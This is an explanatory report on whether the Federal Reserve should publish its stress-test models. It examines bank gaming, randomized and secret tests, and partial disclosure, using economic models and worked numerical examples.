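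Neither safeguard does much about a bank that buys an underpriced asset and keeps it. To stop this, the Fed has to notice the gap in its model and close it. The Board proposed to collect more data, including fuller reports on hedges that its current forms don't cover. The data would show its staff more of what banks are doing, but would also let the Fed give banks credit for more of their hedges in its models.

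Closing the gap could take a while, because the proposal requires the Fed to invite public comment before it makes any model change that would move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or more, or the average bank's by 0.1. In this report's opening example, the model understated losses on $10 billion of loans by $600 million. For a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, correcting the model would move the ratio by 0.6 points, so the bank would keep its advantage while the correction waited for public comment.

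The proposal left the Fed two ways to change its models without waiting for public comment. The Fed would measure the size of a change using the previous year's balance sheets, so it could fix a gap without comment if it acted before banks had moved much money into it. The proposal also defined a model change as a new model or a conceptual change to an old one, so refitting the existing equations to new data would seem to need no comment. The associations asked the Fed to put every model change out for comment, however small, which would have closed the first route. By one account, the final rule still requires comment only on material changes.

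As Barr pointed out, the Board did not quantify gaming. It also put no dollar value on the benefits of disclosure, and simply judged that they justified the costs. The Board could probably have made a rough estimate of gaming, which would have been better than none. The largest banks run their own stress tests on the Fed's scenario and report the projections to the Fed. Where a bank projects larger losses on a group of loans than the Fed's model, the model may be understating the risk. The Fed could add up these differences and watch whether banks buy more of those loans after publication. Banks might lower their projections to hide the differences, so the total would be a low estimate.

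For the 2026 test, the Board had a much simpler protection, because it left the buffers unchanged. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one governor acknowledged that publishing a draft scenario early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, but said the unchanged buffers reduced that risk for the year. This protection ends with the 2027 test.

### What the comments have changed so far

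If outsiders can find errors that the Fed's own reviewers miss, the first round of comments should have turned some up. There is little public evidence that it did. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) reports that the Fed corrected an error in its published model documentation within about three months. The error was in the description of the model that generates the scenario, and PwC doesn't say who found it. The Fed also postponed most of the new models it had proposed in October and largely reused those from 2025, so the immediate effect of asking for comments was to keep the old models in use for another year.

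The smaller market shocks in the final 2026 scenario made the test milder. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, they applied to agency pass-throughs, bonds that pass on payments from pools of mortgages.

In her Mansion House speech, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on stress testing* (2026), Bowman credited two provisions of the final rules to public comments, according to Campbell. The second market shock is probably one of them. In its 2025 notice, the Board only asked whether to use more than one shock, and suggested averaging the losses. In the final rule, it chose to count the larger loss, which is stricter than averaging. If a commenter persuaded the Board to do this, public comment can make the test harder as well as easier.

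The new consultation on the non-interest income model may be a better example of error correction, because the Board asked for help before choosing a replacement. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association have already said in a joint statement that public participation produced a better framework and would help make it more accurate, but they have an obvious interest in saying so. None of the changes described here raised a loss rate that the models had set too low, and those are the errors that banks can exploit and have the least reason to report.

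## The case for publishing the rules and randomizing the draw

When a regulator publishes everything about a test except the outcome of a random draw, it hopes that outsiders can check the whole test for mistakes and that firms still can't safely prepare for only part of it.

### From unseen exams to hospital targets

The idea goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know in advance which part of their subject the examiners would test. They would then have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes his description of this effect as "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

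The political scientist Christopher Hood later named the method "contrived randomness". In *Control Over Bureaucracy*, Hood (1995) treated it as one of four basic ways to control public officials, alongside competition, review and mutual control among colleagues. He expected each to produce worse side effects the more heavily a government relied on it.

Hood and Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, then applied the idea to English hospitals. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood 2006) describes how each local organization in the National Health Service received a public rating of zero to three stars every year from 2001 to 2005. For the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how the ratings would measure them. After managers complained, the inspectorate published its list of targets during the third year. Some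 managers wanted the full formula published before the year began.

Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, compared this demand to asking for a sign on every speed camera that gives its operating hours and the speed that triggers it. Bevan knew the ratings from the inside, having run the inspectorate's office for information on healthcare performance until September 2003. Bevan and Hood wanted to keep the targets but make their relative weights unpredictable. Their example was the Soviet nail factory, probably a legend, that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager doesn't know whether the ministry will measure output by weight or by number, making enormous nails is a gamble, because they score very well on the first measure but terribly on the second.

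The early star ratings were a secret test, because officials chose the method and didn't disclose it. A test with unpredictable weights would be randomized only if the ministry published both formulas and the odds of using each. Bevan and Hood didn't draw this distinction, but it matters to a firm that wants to plan or complain. With both formulas published, the manager of the nail factory could check them for errors and work out the factory's result under each.

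They also saw two dangers. A known inspection date prompts an organization to examine itself carefully, and purely random timing would lose that benefit. And if the basis of assessment becomes too unpredictable, managers may give up on strategy and produce "fatalistic, lottery playing responses". They therefore wanted only some randomness, as part of a broader mix of controls. They did not say how much randomness, or why a manager would respond to it by making a mixture of nails instead of gambling on enormous ones. Economists have worked on both questions.

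### Hidden patrols and announced patrols

Suppose the police have enough cars to watch 20% of a road, and the fine for speeding is 100. If they hide the cars in random places, a driver who speeds on any stretch has a one in five chance of being fined, so the expected fine is 20. A driver who gains 15 from speeding will slow down everywhere. If the police announce where the cars are, the same driver will slow down on the watched 20% and speed on the rest.

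Now suppose speeding is worth 30 to the driver. The expected fine of 20 is too low to deter anyone, so hidden patrols stop no speeding. Announced patrols still stop a fifth of it, because a driver who speeds on the watched stretch is sure to be fined 100.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Edward Lazear used speeding as a metaphor for school exams and concluded that incentives should be concentrated on those who find it hard to act. The school should announce exactly what the test requires to students who find learning hard, because they will study nothing if the test could cover any part of the syllabus.

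The police can also combine the two methods. They might keep most of the cars in the garage one day in three and use the savings to watch 30% of the road, at random places, on the other two days. If drivers know which days are which, the average penalty for speeding on a patrol day is 30. If the police send out slightly more cars on slightly fewer days, the average penalty rises just above 30 and even the second driver slows down.

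| What speeding is worth | Hidden patrols every day | Announced patrols | Hidden patrols two days in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Stop all of it | Stop 20% | Stop about 67% |
| 30 | Stop none | Stop 20% | Stop about 67% |
| 120 | Stop none | Stop none | Stop none |

If drivers are split evenly between the first two kinds, hidden patrols every day stop half the speeding, less than the mixed method does. In a related result, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimize crime may do best with intermittent crackdowns instead of even surveillance.

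Whether a random draw deters a bank depends on both the penalty and the odds of exposure. The loan swap from the opening example, which cut the bank's required capital by $300 million, saves it $30 million a year if capital again costs an extra ten cents per dollar. A draw with a one in five chance of exposing the swap deters the bank only if exposure costs it more than $150 million. A regulator that can't impose a penalty that large would do better to announce part of the test, so it can at least be sure of compliance on that part.

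Lazear assumed that test-takers had no private information about themselves. Firms usually have some, because a firm knows better than its regulator which safety work is cheap for it. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer built their model around this private information.

### Why open contracts fail when the firm knows more

Imagine a regulator of chemical plants that wants every plant to prevent both leaks and fires. Half the plants find leaks cheaper to prevent and the other half find fires cheaper. Only the plant knows which kind it is. The harder task costs λ times as much per unit of effort as the easier one. If a plant puts effort *E* into its easier task and *H* into its harder one, its total cost is

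*Cost = ½(E + λH)².*

The regulator sees a score for each task, equal to the plant's effort plus a random measurement error. It pays a fixed sum plus a set rate for each point on each score, so the reward is linear. In practice the "payment" could be a lower capital requirement or a smaller fine. The regulator values effort on both tasks but puts δ times as much weight on whichever gets less:

*Benefit = (δ × smaller effort + larger effort) ÷ (δ + 1).*

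Suppose the harder task costs a plant 1.2 times as much as the easier one. If the regulator openly pays the same rate for both scores, each plant works only on its easier task. When leaks are the easier task, the regulator has to pay 1.2 times as much for fires to get the plant to work on both, say 0.40 per point for leaks and 0.48 for fires. The plant then doesn't care how it divides its effort, and is generously assumed to divide it equally. It puts 0.182 into each task, receives 0.16, and keeps 0.08 after costs of 0.08.

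Since the regulator can't tell the plants apart, it has to let each one choose between this contract, meant for plants that find leaks easier to prevent, and its mirror image, meant for those that find fires easier. But a plant that finds leaks easier does better with the mirror contract, which pays 0.48 for preventing leaks. It puts 0.48 into preventing leaks, ignores fires and keeps 0.115 after its costs, compared with 0.08 from the contract meant for it. The other kind of plant does the same in reverse, so no plant does both tasks.

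The regulator could add a fixed payment of 0.035 to the first contract, just enough to retain the plants for which leaks are easier than fires. But the plants for which fires are easier already wanted this contract because it pays well for fires, and the added payment makes them want it more. They would keep 0.150 from it and 0.08 from their own.

No choice of rates or fixed payments solves this problem. Each contract has to pay more for the task that its intended plant finds harder. The other kind of plant finds that task easier, so it always earns more from the contract than the intended plant does. The kind of plant doing worse under its own contract can therefore gain by taking the other's, and if both are doing equally well, either can gain by switching. The regulator can get one kind of plant to do both tasks if it overpays the other kind to do only one, or it can accept that every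 plant will do only its easier task. The result holds even if the harder task costs just 1% more. An appendix to the paper extends it to tasks that compete less directly for a firm's effort, as long as equal open rates would still lead the firm to put all its effort into its easier task.

### What the coin-flip does

Suppose the regulator publishes two formulas and announces that it will flip a coin to choose between them after the plants have acted. Under one formula, the regulator pays β per point for leaks and *k*β per point for fires, and the other reverses the rates. The weights are either (1, *k*) or (*k*, 1), with *k* between −1 and 1. This is both a randomized test and an opaque incentive scheme, meaning that the firm must act before it knows how heavily each measure will count.

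Suppose *k* = 0, so that only the score on the drawn task counts, and β = 0.88. A plant that puts 0.4 into its easier task and nothing into the other receives either 0.352 or nothing, depending on the draw (ignoring the fixed payment and measurement errors). If it divides its effort more evenly, the two possible payments move closer together. A plant that dislikes risk will accept a lower average income for this, so it puts some effort into the harder task as insurance.

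Ederer and colleagues derive two equations for a plant's choice when it does some of both tasks:

*(1) E + λH = β(1 + k) ÷ (λ + 1)*

*(2) exp[rβ(1 − k)(E − H)] = (λ − k) ÷ (1 − kλ)*

Equation (1) gives total effort, with each unit on the harder task weighted by its higher cost. If the plant adds one unit of effort to each task, its reward rises by β + *k*β however the coin lands. The plant stops adding effort when the extra cost reaches that amount.

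Equation (2) gives the gap between the two efforts. In it, *r* measures risk aversion, and β(1 − *k*)(*E* − *H*) is how much less the plant receives if the draw favors its harder task. The left side is therefore the value to the plant of an extra dollar after a bad draw, divided by its value after a good one. With *k* = 0, the right side is λ. The plant keeps shifting effort toward the harder task until a dollar is worth only 1.2 times as much after a bad draw as after a good one, which exactly offsets the task's higher cost.

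With *r* = 5, equation (1) gives *E* + 1.2*H* = 0.88 ÷ 2.2 = 0.4. Equation (2) becomes exp[4.4(*E* − *H*)] = 1.2, so the gap is 0.182 ÷ 4.4 = 0.041. Solving the two equations gives efforts of about 0.204 on the easier task and 0.163 on the harder one. The plant's two possible payments are now about 0.180 and 0.143, which are much closer together than 0.352 and nothing. An open contract that pays 0.4 per point for both tasks would have the same total effort cost of 0.08, but the plant would put 0.4 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one.

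The result depends heavily on risk aversion. The table keeps everything else fixed:

| Risk aversion (*r*) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.401 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.204 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.177 |

Below an *r* of about 0.52, the plant again ignores the harder task and gambles that the test won't cover it. Bevan and Hood feared this kind of gamble, but the plant takes it because it doesn't much mind the risk, not out of fatalism.

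The regulator can make the gamble riskier for the plant by choosing a smaller *k*. At *k* = −0.5, with β raised to 1.76 to keep total effort the same, the plant attends to both tasks whenever *r* is above about 0.06. But when *k* is negative, a good score on the task not chosen by the draw reduces the plant's reward. It's hard to imagine a safety regulator defending a rule that would have fined a plant less if it had prevented fewer fires.

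### When the coin-flip is worth its cost

The coin-flip exposes the plant to risk, and in the model the regulator has to compensate it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract does better than the coin-flip if any of these conditions holds:

- The regulator knows which task each firm finds harder.
- Firms find both tasks equally costly, and the measurement errors on the two tasks are not perfectly correlated.
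- Firms are not risk-averse enough for the coin-flip to get them to do both tasks.
- The regulator's preference for balance is no stronger than the firm's preference for its easier task (δ is no larger than λ).

The first condition is the most useful in practice. A regulator that knows what a firm neglects can openly raise the reward for it, without a lottery. Likewise, a bank regulator that knows which loans its model underprices should correct the model. A draw can help only with weak spots the regulator hasn't identified.

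We can check the last condition with the same numbers. If δ is 2, the efforts under the coin-flip are worth 0.177 to the regulator, compared with 0.133 under the open contract with equal rates. If δ is 1.1, the open contract is better, at 0.190 compared with 0.183, so a regulator that cares this little about the neglected task should let each plant specialize.

The coin-flip works best when firms only slightly prefer one task, when they are very risk-averse and their scores contain little error, or when the errors on the two scores are small or tend to move together. In the extreme versions of these cases, a regulator that cares enough about getting both tasks done does almost as well as if it could see which kind of firm it was dealing with.

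Measurement error hurts the coin-flip more than the open menu because the coin-flip puts most of the reward on one score, so the firm can't count on good luck in one score to offset bad luck in the other. Suppose δ is 2, *r* is 5 and the errors are independent with a variance of 0.02. After payments, the best coin-flip leaves the regulator with about 0.063, and the best open menu with 0.056. If the variance doubles to 0.04, the coin-flip leaves 0.044 and the open menu 0.050. A regulator with noisy tests should therefore improve its measurements before it considers randomizing the tests.

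In the model, a plant can refuse the contract, so the regulator has to pay it to accept the risk that randomization creates. A real bank or chemical company can't refuse regulation except by leaving the business, so its regulator may ignore the cost of that risk, which makes randomization look better than it is. The cost remains, and it may show up as spare capital, higher prices or useful projects that the firm avoids.

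### Would a large company mind the gamble?

In the example, a plant works on the harder task only if its risk aversion times the amount at stake in the draw exceeds 0.182 (the natural logarithm of 1.2). The amount at stake is 0.352, which is what a plant working only on its easier task would win or lose on the coin flip. This condition makes it possible to guess how large the stakes must be for a real company.

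Suppose a bank with $100 billion of capital is as cautious about that sum as a fairly careful investor is about savings (a relative risk aversion of 3, in economists' terms). The bank would respond only if the draw made a difference of about $6 billion to its wealth. An equally cautious firm with $100 million of capital would respond to a draw worth $6 million. The bank may be less cautious than this, because its shareholders can spread their money over many companies and have little reason to pay for insurance against a single draw.

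If a company doesn't mind risk and its reward is linear in the test result, a random draw affects it no more than a published average does. Suppose the Fed drew one of five published models to score the loan swap from the opening example. Four of the models project a loss of $300 million on the new loans, and one correctly projects $900 million. The average projection is $420 million, below the $600 million that all five project for the old loans. The bank makes the swap, just as it would if the Fed openly averaged all five models.

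Large companies are sometimes cautious, though, as banks' management buffers show. A bad draw that pushes a bank below its requirement can do more harm than a good draw does good, because it triggers limits on dividends and bonuses. The managers who choose the loans may also be far more cautious than the shareholders, because they can't diversify their careers. The head of lending may care about a $10 million draw that is trivial to the bank's shareholders if it could reduce his or her bonus.

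Repeating the draw makes it less risky for a firm to neglect some tasks. A firm that faces a new draw every month will get roughly the average result over a few years, whichever tasks it neglects. The Fed's two-year averaging would have a similar effect on any random element in the stress test. Barr and Bowman's earlier disagreement about volatility is also relevant here, because a random draw disciplines a cautious firm only by making its results less certain.

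### Pass marks, and a simpler open rule

Many tests are pass-fail. If the passing threshold is 60, a score of 61 is worth the same as a 95. Risk aversion then no longer affects a firm's behavior, because the firm receives either the whole reward or nothing. It cannot insure itself by balancing its scores and can only try to raise its chance of passing.

Suppose the regulator flips a coin to decide which of two scores must reach 60. A strong firm can score 65 on both tasks, or 85 on one and 40 on the other. It chooses the balanced scores because they always pass. A weak firm can score 55 on both, or 75 on one and 30 on the other. Balanced scores would always fail, so it concentrates on one task and passes half the time. The coin flip thus leads the weak firm, which the regulator probably worries about more, to neglect a task. Like the driver who gains 30 from speeding, this firm might respond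 better to a definite and limited demand.

Ederer and colleagues point to a related limit in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task either succeeds or fails and effort changes only the odds. In that model, randomizing between the tasks would not balance effort, even for a risk-averse firm. MacDonald and Marx found that when a principal wants both tasks done, the best contract rewards success on one task more if the other also succeeds.

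That suggests an alternative to the coin-flip, an open rule that counts only the lower score. If the chemical regulator could measure effort exactly and paid 0.88 per point of the lower score, both kinds of plant would put effort of 0.182 into each task. Their total effort cost would be the same 0.08, the regulator wouldn't need to know which kind was which, and the plants wouldn't face the risk of a random draw. The proof that open contracts fail doesn't apply to this rule, which isn't linear.

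Ederer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, if the regulator could use contracts of any form, an open one would do better than any coin-flip. For every choice of effort, it would give the firm the same expected satisfaction as the coin-flip, at a lower cost to the regulator. They object that such contracts would be complicated to describe and hard to understand. That is a fair objection to the exact contract in their proof, but a weak one to a simple rule such as "your lower score counts". The Fed's new rule, which counts the larger loss from two market shocks, is already similar.

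Randomization therefore has a narrower but still important use, which is when a regulator can't test everything. A regulator can count the weakest score only if it measures them all, and inspections and exams cost money. The driving examiner from the earlier example has time for only three of the twenty maneuvers, and announcing which three would lead learners to practice nothing else.

Ederer and colleagues extend their model to this case, with a linear reward for each task in the draw. Suppose each learner dislikes one maneuver, which takes 1.2 times as much effort as the others. With total effort held constant, drawing ten maneuvers instead of three makes the shortfall in practice on the disliked one about six times as large. If the examiner draws seventeen or more, the learner doesn't practice it at all, because a learner who will be tested on nearly everything runs little risk of one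 bad maneuver dominating the result. A shorter draw increases that risk, so the regulator gets more balanced preparation with less testing, but the learner's result depends more on luck.

### Can the regulator bind itself to the draw?

The coin flip works only if firms believe it is fair. Suppose a plant that finds leaks easier to deal with than fires suspects that the regulator will favor leaks, and puts the chance that leaks are chosen at 75% instead of 50%. In the earlier example, its effort on fires would drop from 0.163 to 0.049. If it put the chance above about 83%, it would ignore fires.

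In the model, the regulator doesn't have to commit to the odds in advance. If it chooses them at the same time as the firms choose their efforts, it still ends up at fifty-fifty. If firms expected it to favor leaks, they would put more effort into leaks overall, and the regulator could save money by rewarding fires instead. An earlier version of the paper let the regulator choose the formula after seeing the scores. In that version, firms balance their efforts even more, because they expect the regulator to pick whichever formula pays them less.

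This reassurance depends on the regulator wanting to pay as little as possible. A bank supervisor may instead be tempted to be lenient once the scores are in. If the draw selects a harsh scenario and a major bank does badly during a market panic, officials may want to draw again. They might also want to spare a bank that a senior politician has defended. Firms that expect this leniency will neglect whatever they think the regulator would be reluctant to punish.

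A regulator can remove some of the temptation by publishing the formulas and odds in advance, holding the draw in public and giving up the power to repeat it. It would still have to prove that the draw was fair and accept results that look arbitrary, such as two equally safe plants receiving different rewards because one prepared better for fires and the draw favored leaks. The commitment is hardest to keep when the result is embarrassing, and a regulator that discards one result will have trouble convincing firms that it will honor the next.

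## Does secrecy deter useful activity as well as gaming?

A bank that can't see the regulator's model may avoid any asset the model might mark down, including assets it knows to be sound. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) works out when the loss of these good investments outweighs the benefit of preventing gaming.

### A bank that knows more than its regulator

In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows ω, the value the risky asset would have in a crisis. The regulator sees only *s*, a noisy signal from its stress test model that tends to be higher when ω is higher. The safe asset always passes the test, and the risky one passes if *s* reaches a threshold. If the risky asset fails, the regulator makes the bank switch to the safe one, and the bank bears a cost *c*, such as a fall in its share price.

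If a risky asset passes the test, the bank profits from it whatever the value of ω, because other people bear part of the damage in a crisis. Society gains only if ω is high enough. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank can work out *s* before it chooses by running its own asset through the equations.

The numbers from here on are an illustration, not estimates for real banks. Every ω from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the bank invests and passes, it gains 1 and society gains ω − 0.5, which is a loss when ω is below 0.5. The signal also runs from 0 to 1, with the density that Leitner and Williams (2020) used for the charts in an earlier draft:

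*f(s | ω) = 2[sω + (1 − s)(1 − ω)]*

With a passing threshold of *t*, the asset's chance of passing is then

*P(pass) = (1 − t)² + 2t(1 − t)ω*

At a threshold of 0.5, the probability of passing is 0.25 + 0.5ω. The worst asset passes a quarter of the time and the best one three quarters of the time, so the regulator's model is not very good. The most society could gain under any policy is 0.125 on average, counting cases without investment as zero. That would happen if the bank invested exactly when ω was above 0.5 and always passed.

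### What the bank does with a public model and a hidden one

Suppose the regulator publishes the model and the bank finds that its asset's signal is above 0.5. The bank is certain to pass, so it gains 1 by investing, whatever it knows about ω. It will buy even an asset with an ω of 0.1, at a loss to society of 0.4. If the signal is below 0.5, the bank is certain to fail and chooses the safe asset, even if it knows that the risky one is excellent. Its own knowledge, which is better than the regulator's, no longer affects the decision. With the model published, society gains 0.042 on average. Leitner and Williams compare a published pass to a green light in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University blog post about their work.

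If the model is secret, the bank has to estimate its chance of passing, *p*, from what it knows about the asset. Its average payoff from investing is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, so it invests if *p* is at least *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank invests only when ω is above some cutoff.

If failing costs the bank 1, it needs at least an even chance of passing. With a threshold of 0.5, it has that chance when ω is 0.5 or more, which is exactly when society wants it to invest. The average gain to society doubles to 0.083. The bank in this model cares only about its average profit, so secrecy can work even on a firm that doesn't mind risk, which random weights would not affect. Secrecy works here because failure is costly and bad assets fail more often.

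If failing costs the bank 3, it needs a 75% chance of passing to invest. Only the best asset offers that, so the bank stops investing and society gains nothing. Publishing the model would be better, even though the bank would game it.

At this threshold, secrecy is better than publication when the cost of failing is between one third and about 2.2. Below one third, the bank invests in everything anyway, so hiding the model makes no difference. Above 2.2, society loses more from the bank avoiding good investments than it gains from the bank avoiding bad ones.

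### Making the secret test easier

A regulator that sees banks holding back can lower the passing threshold. In the case where failing costs 3, lowering the secret threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the chance of passing 0.5625 + 0.375ω, which reaches 75% when ω is 0.5. The bank again invests exactly when society wants it to, its good assets fail less often, and society gains 0.109.

Leitner and Williams's first main result is that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can choose the threshold freely. In their argument, the regulator starts with the best possible published test and hides the model. If the bank's cutoff is still at or below society's, secrecy has removed only bad investments. If the bank has become too cautious, the regulator can lower the threshold until the two cutoffs match. All the remaining investments are then good, and more of them pass than before. The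 proof assumes that the bank cares enough about failing the test for secrecy to change its behavior.

The best secret test still allows a little gaming. When the penalty for failing is 3, the best threshold is about 0.24, and the bank invests whenever ω is above 0.46. Assets just below 0.5 do society very little harm, and the lower threshold lets more good assets pass.

In this illustration, the best threshold for a published test is 0.5, whatever failing costs the bank. If failing costs 3, a regulator that publishes its model would need to make the test harder than before. But if failing costs only 0.2, the best secret threshold is about 0.68, so the regulator should make the test easier when it publishes. Tarullo suggested in his 2017 farewell speech that the Fed would have to raise capital requirements materially if it published its models. Leitner and Williams think this is only partly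 right, because whether the test should become harder or easier depends on how much failing costs the bank.

The Fed has less freedom than the regulator in the theorem. It sets the minimum capital ratio and the 2.5% floor by regulation, so it can't easily adjust them each time banks become too cautious. It can make the test milder or harsher by changing the scenario, but it also has other reasons for choosing a scenario. Its test no longer produces a simple pass or fail, so the nearest equivalent to the penalty for failing is what a bank loses when its buffer is higher than it expected.

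### Telling the bank part of the answer

Partial disclosure gives the regulator another way to make a bank more or less cautious. In Leitner and Williams's simplest version, the regulator promises to tell the bank only whether the signal is above or below some level.

Suppose failing costs 3 and the law fixes the passing threshold at 0.5. Full secrecy would stop all investment. The regulator instead promises to warn the bank whenever the signal is below one third. If no warning comes, the bank knows the signal is at least one third. For an asset with an ω of 0.5, this raises the chance of passing from 50% to 75%, which is just enough for the bank to invest. The bank still avoids assets with a lower ω. Society gains 0.083, compared with nothing under full secrecy and 0.042 under full disclosure.

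The regulator needs to give a reckless bank a different message. If the bank loses only 0.2 by failing, it invests whenever its chance of passing is at least one in six. At a secret threshold of 0.5, even the worst asset has a better chance than that, so the bank invests in every asset. The regulator could raise the threshold to 0.68, but it would then fail many good assets, and society would gain only 0.045.

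The regulator does better to keep the threshold at 0.5 and promise to tell the bank whenever the signal is at least 0.6. If the bank is told this, it invests in any asset. If it isn't, it can pass only when the signal is between 0.5 and 0.6. An asset with an ω of 0.5 then has exactly a one-in-six chance of passing, so the bank avoids any worse asset. Society gains 0.053 in total. Some bad assets still pass when the signal is at least 0.6, but they are less common at high signals.

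The table gives society's average gain in the illustration:

| Policy | Failing costs the bank 0.2 | Failing costs 1 | Failing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, threshold 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Secret model, threshold 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Secret model, best threshold | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.110 |
| Partial disclosure, threshold 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.083 (no message needed) | 0.083 |

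Leitner and Williams prove that if this kind of regulator can choose the threshold freely, it should reveal either nothing or some of the passing signals. Revealing some is more likely to be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do society little harm. If the threshold is fixed and banks are overcautious, the regulator should reveal some of the failing signals, as in the example with the warning.

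More complicated messages can do better still. The regulator could give the same green light to the assets with the highest signals and to a few with very low ones. The bank would then stay careful, because a green light would no longer guarantee a pass. But if a regulator encouraged banks to buy some of the assets its own model rated worst, and then failed them for it, nobody would trust its messages for long.

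The sample portfolios that the Fed began publishing in 2019 partially disclosed how it scores loans. Leitner and Williams think these samples could push banks toward the same assets, because a bank knows how the Fed will score a loan that resembles the sample but not how it will score an unusual one. Banks would then make too many loans like those in the sample and too few of the loans they know best.

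### One threshold for very different banks

So far the regulator has known how much the bank minds failing. Suppose instead that three banks in four lose 0.01 by failing, the fourth loses 100, and all of them face the same secret threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the first three invest in every asset and the fourth invests in none. To get the fourth to invest in good assets, the regulator has to lower the threshold to about 0.01, which lets the other three pass with almost any asset. The best secret threshold yields an average gain of 0.032 per bank. Publishing the model yields 0.042, because once banks know the signal, it no longer matters how much they mind failing.

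Differences between banks don't by themselves make publication the better policy, though. If half the banks were of each kind, the regulator could set the threshold at 0.01 to suit the cautious half and gain 0.063 on average, which is more than it would gain from publication. Leitner and Williams show that publication is sure to be better if banks differ enough and the published test is already fairly good. When society would not gain from every bank investing, "fairly good" means that the published test achieves more than half of what a perfect model would. In this illustration it achieves only a third, so which policy is better depends on the mix of banks.

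This condition may apply to the Fed, which uses one set of models and one minimum ratio for 32 banks. A bank whose result is well under the 2.5% floor loses nothing if the result is slightly worse, while a bank with a thin management buffer might have to cut its dividend. This argument for publication would hold even if the regulator gave no weight to the banks' convenience, unlike the usual argument that banks need to plan.

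The model's accuracy also matters, in a way that is hard to predict. With a fixed threshold, Leitner and Williams found examples in which secrecy was best if the model was moderately accurate, but publication was best if it was very accurate or very inaccurate. A very accurate model leaves little to game, so the regulator can tell the bank what to do. Under a very inaccurate one, good assets are not much more likely to pass than bad ones, so a bank that fears failing a secret test may avoid both.

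### Failing a bank that deserves to pass

The cautious bank in the earlier example loses 3 by failing and faces a secret threshold of 0.25. It invests only when ω is above 0.5, so every risky asset the regulator tests is good for society. The regulator knows this but still has to fail about 16% of these assets, because their signals are below 0.25. In each of these cases, it would do better to ignore its model and let the bank pass.

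If banks expect the regulator to pass everyone, they have no reason to avoid bad assets. They would invest in everything, and society's average gain would be zero. The threat of failure works only if the regulator sometimes fails a bank that has behaved well.

A regulator that can't commit to a threshold will still fail some banks, because it will learn to expect worse assets. In the illustration, the two sides settle at a threshold of about 0.16. The bank invests whenever ω is above 0.17, and the regulator passes any asset that it expects to benefit society, given the signal and the bank's decision to invest. Society gains 0.075, about a third less than with a firm commitment but more than with a published model. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that secrecy is still better than full disclosure when the regulator can't commit.

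Partial disclosure also requires the regulator to commit to rules for what it tells banks. After seeing a high signal, the regulator would rather withhold the green light, because a bank without one is more careful and will still pass. But if the regulator withholds green lights whenever it likes, a bank can no longer infer from the lack of one that its signal is low, and the reckless bank goes back to investing in everything. Leitner and Williams think a promise to follow fixed rules is realistic for an annual test, since banks can watch whether the regulator keeps its word. That seems right for a rule about which assets get a green light, which outsiders can check later, but it is less obvious for a secret threshold that the regulator applies with a hidden model.

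These calculations count only one social cost of failing a bank, the investment it gives up. An earlier version by Leitner and Williams (2017) adds a further social cost, such as the disruption when a bank has to rebuild its portfolio. With a secret threshold of 0.5 and a private cost of 1, more than a third of the banks that invest fail the test. If the further social cost is more than about 0.22 per failure, publishing the model is better, because a bank that can see the model never submits an asset that will fail.

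A very large penalty would make failures rare. If a bank loses 100 by failing, a threshold of 0.01 gives society almost the full 0.125, and only about one investing bank in two hundred fails. But all of those failing banks would have chosen good assets, and each would lose a hundred times what it stood to gain. Few regulators could impose such a penalty, and those that could would face great pressure to make exceptions.

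### Vague answers in later theory

Later work has mostly supported partial disclosure, under different assumptions about commitment and what the firm knows. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies experts who can reject a proposal but can't dictate it. In the main example, the expert is an auditor, and a company manager wants to report the highest possible value for an asset. The auditor has a preferred value between 1 and 9. Her loss is 1 if she rejects the report and the square of the gap between the report and her preferred value if she accepts it, so she accepts any report within 1 of that value.

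If the auditor says nothing, the manager reports 8, which she rejects three times in four, and her average loss is 0.83. If she tells him her exact value, he reports 1 more than that, the most she will accept, and her loss is 1. She does best by naming a range. With five equal ranges, the manager always reports a value that she accepts, because he can't tell how much higher he could go, and her loss falls to about 0.25.

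Matsuno's auditor doesn't commit in advance to what she will say or accept, but whatever she says must be true. This matters because Leitner and Williams thought that a regulator that couldn't commit to a disclosure rule might have to choose between full secrecy and full disclosure. Matsuno names the Fed's stress test as another application. But the manager in the main model has no private information, and the difficulty with banks is that they know their assets better than the Fed does. Matsuno finds that private information weakens the expert's influence.

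The manager may also choose a deal because it is easy to inflate. In one of Matsuno's examples, the manager picks a deal worth 42 on average over one worth 48 because he expects to report 51.5 for the first and 50 for the second. Good guidance on how to value a deal doesn't prevent this. Similarly, good guidance on a bank's current loans wouldn't stop the bank from swapping them for loans whose risk the model understates.

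Computer scientists have reached similar conclusions about automated decisions on loans, jobs and university places, where applicants change their details to get a better result. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), for example, finds that releasing partial information about the decision rule can help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same.

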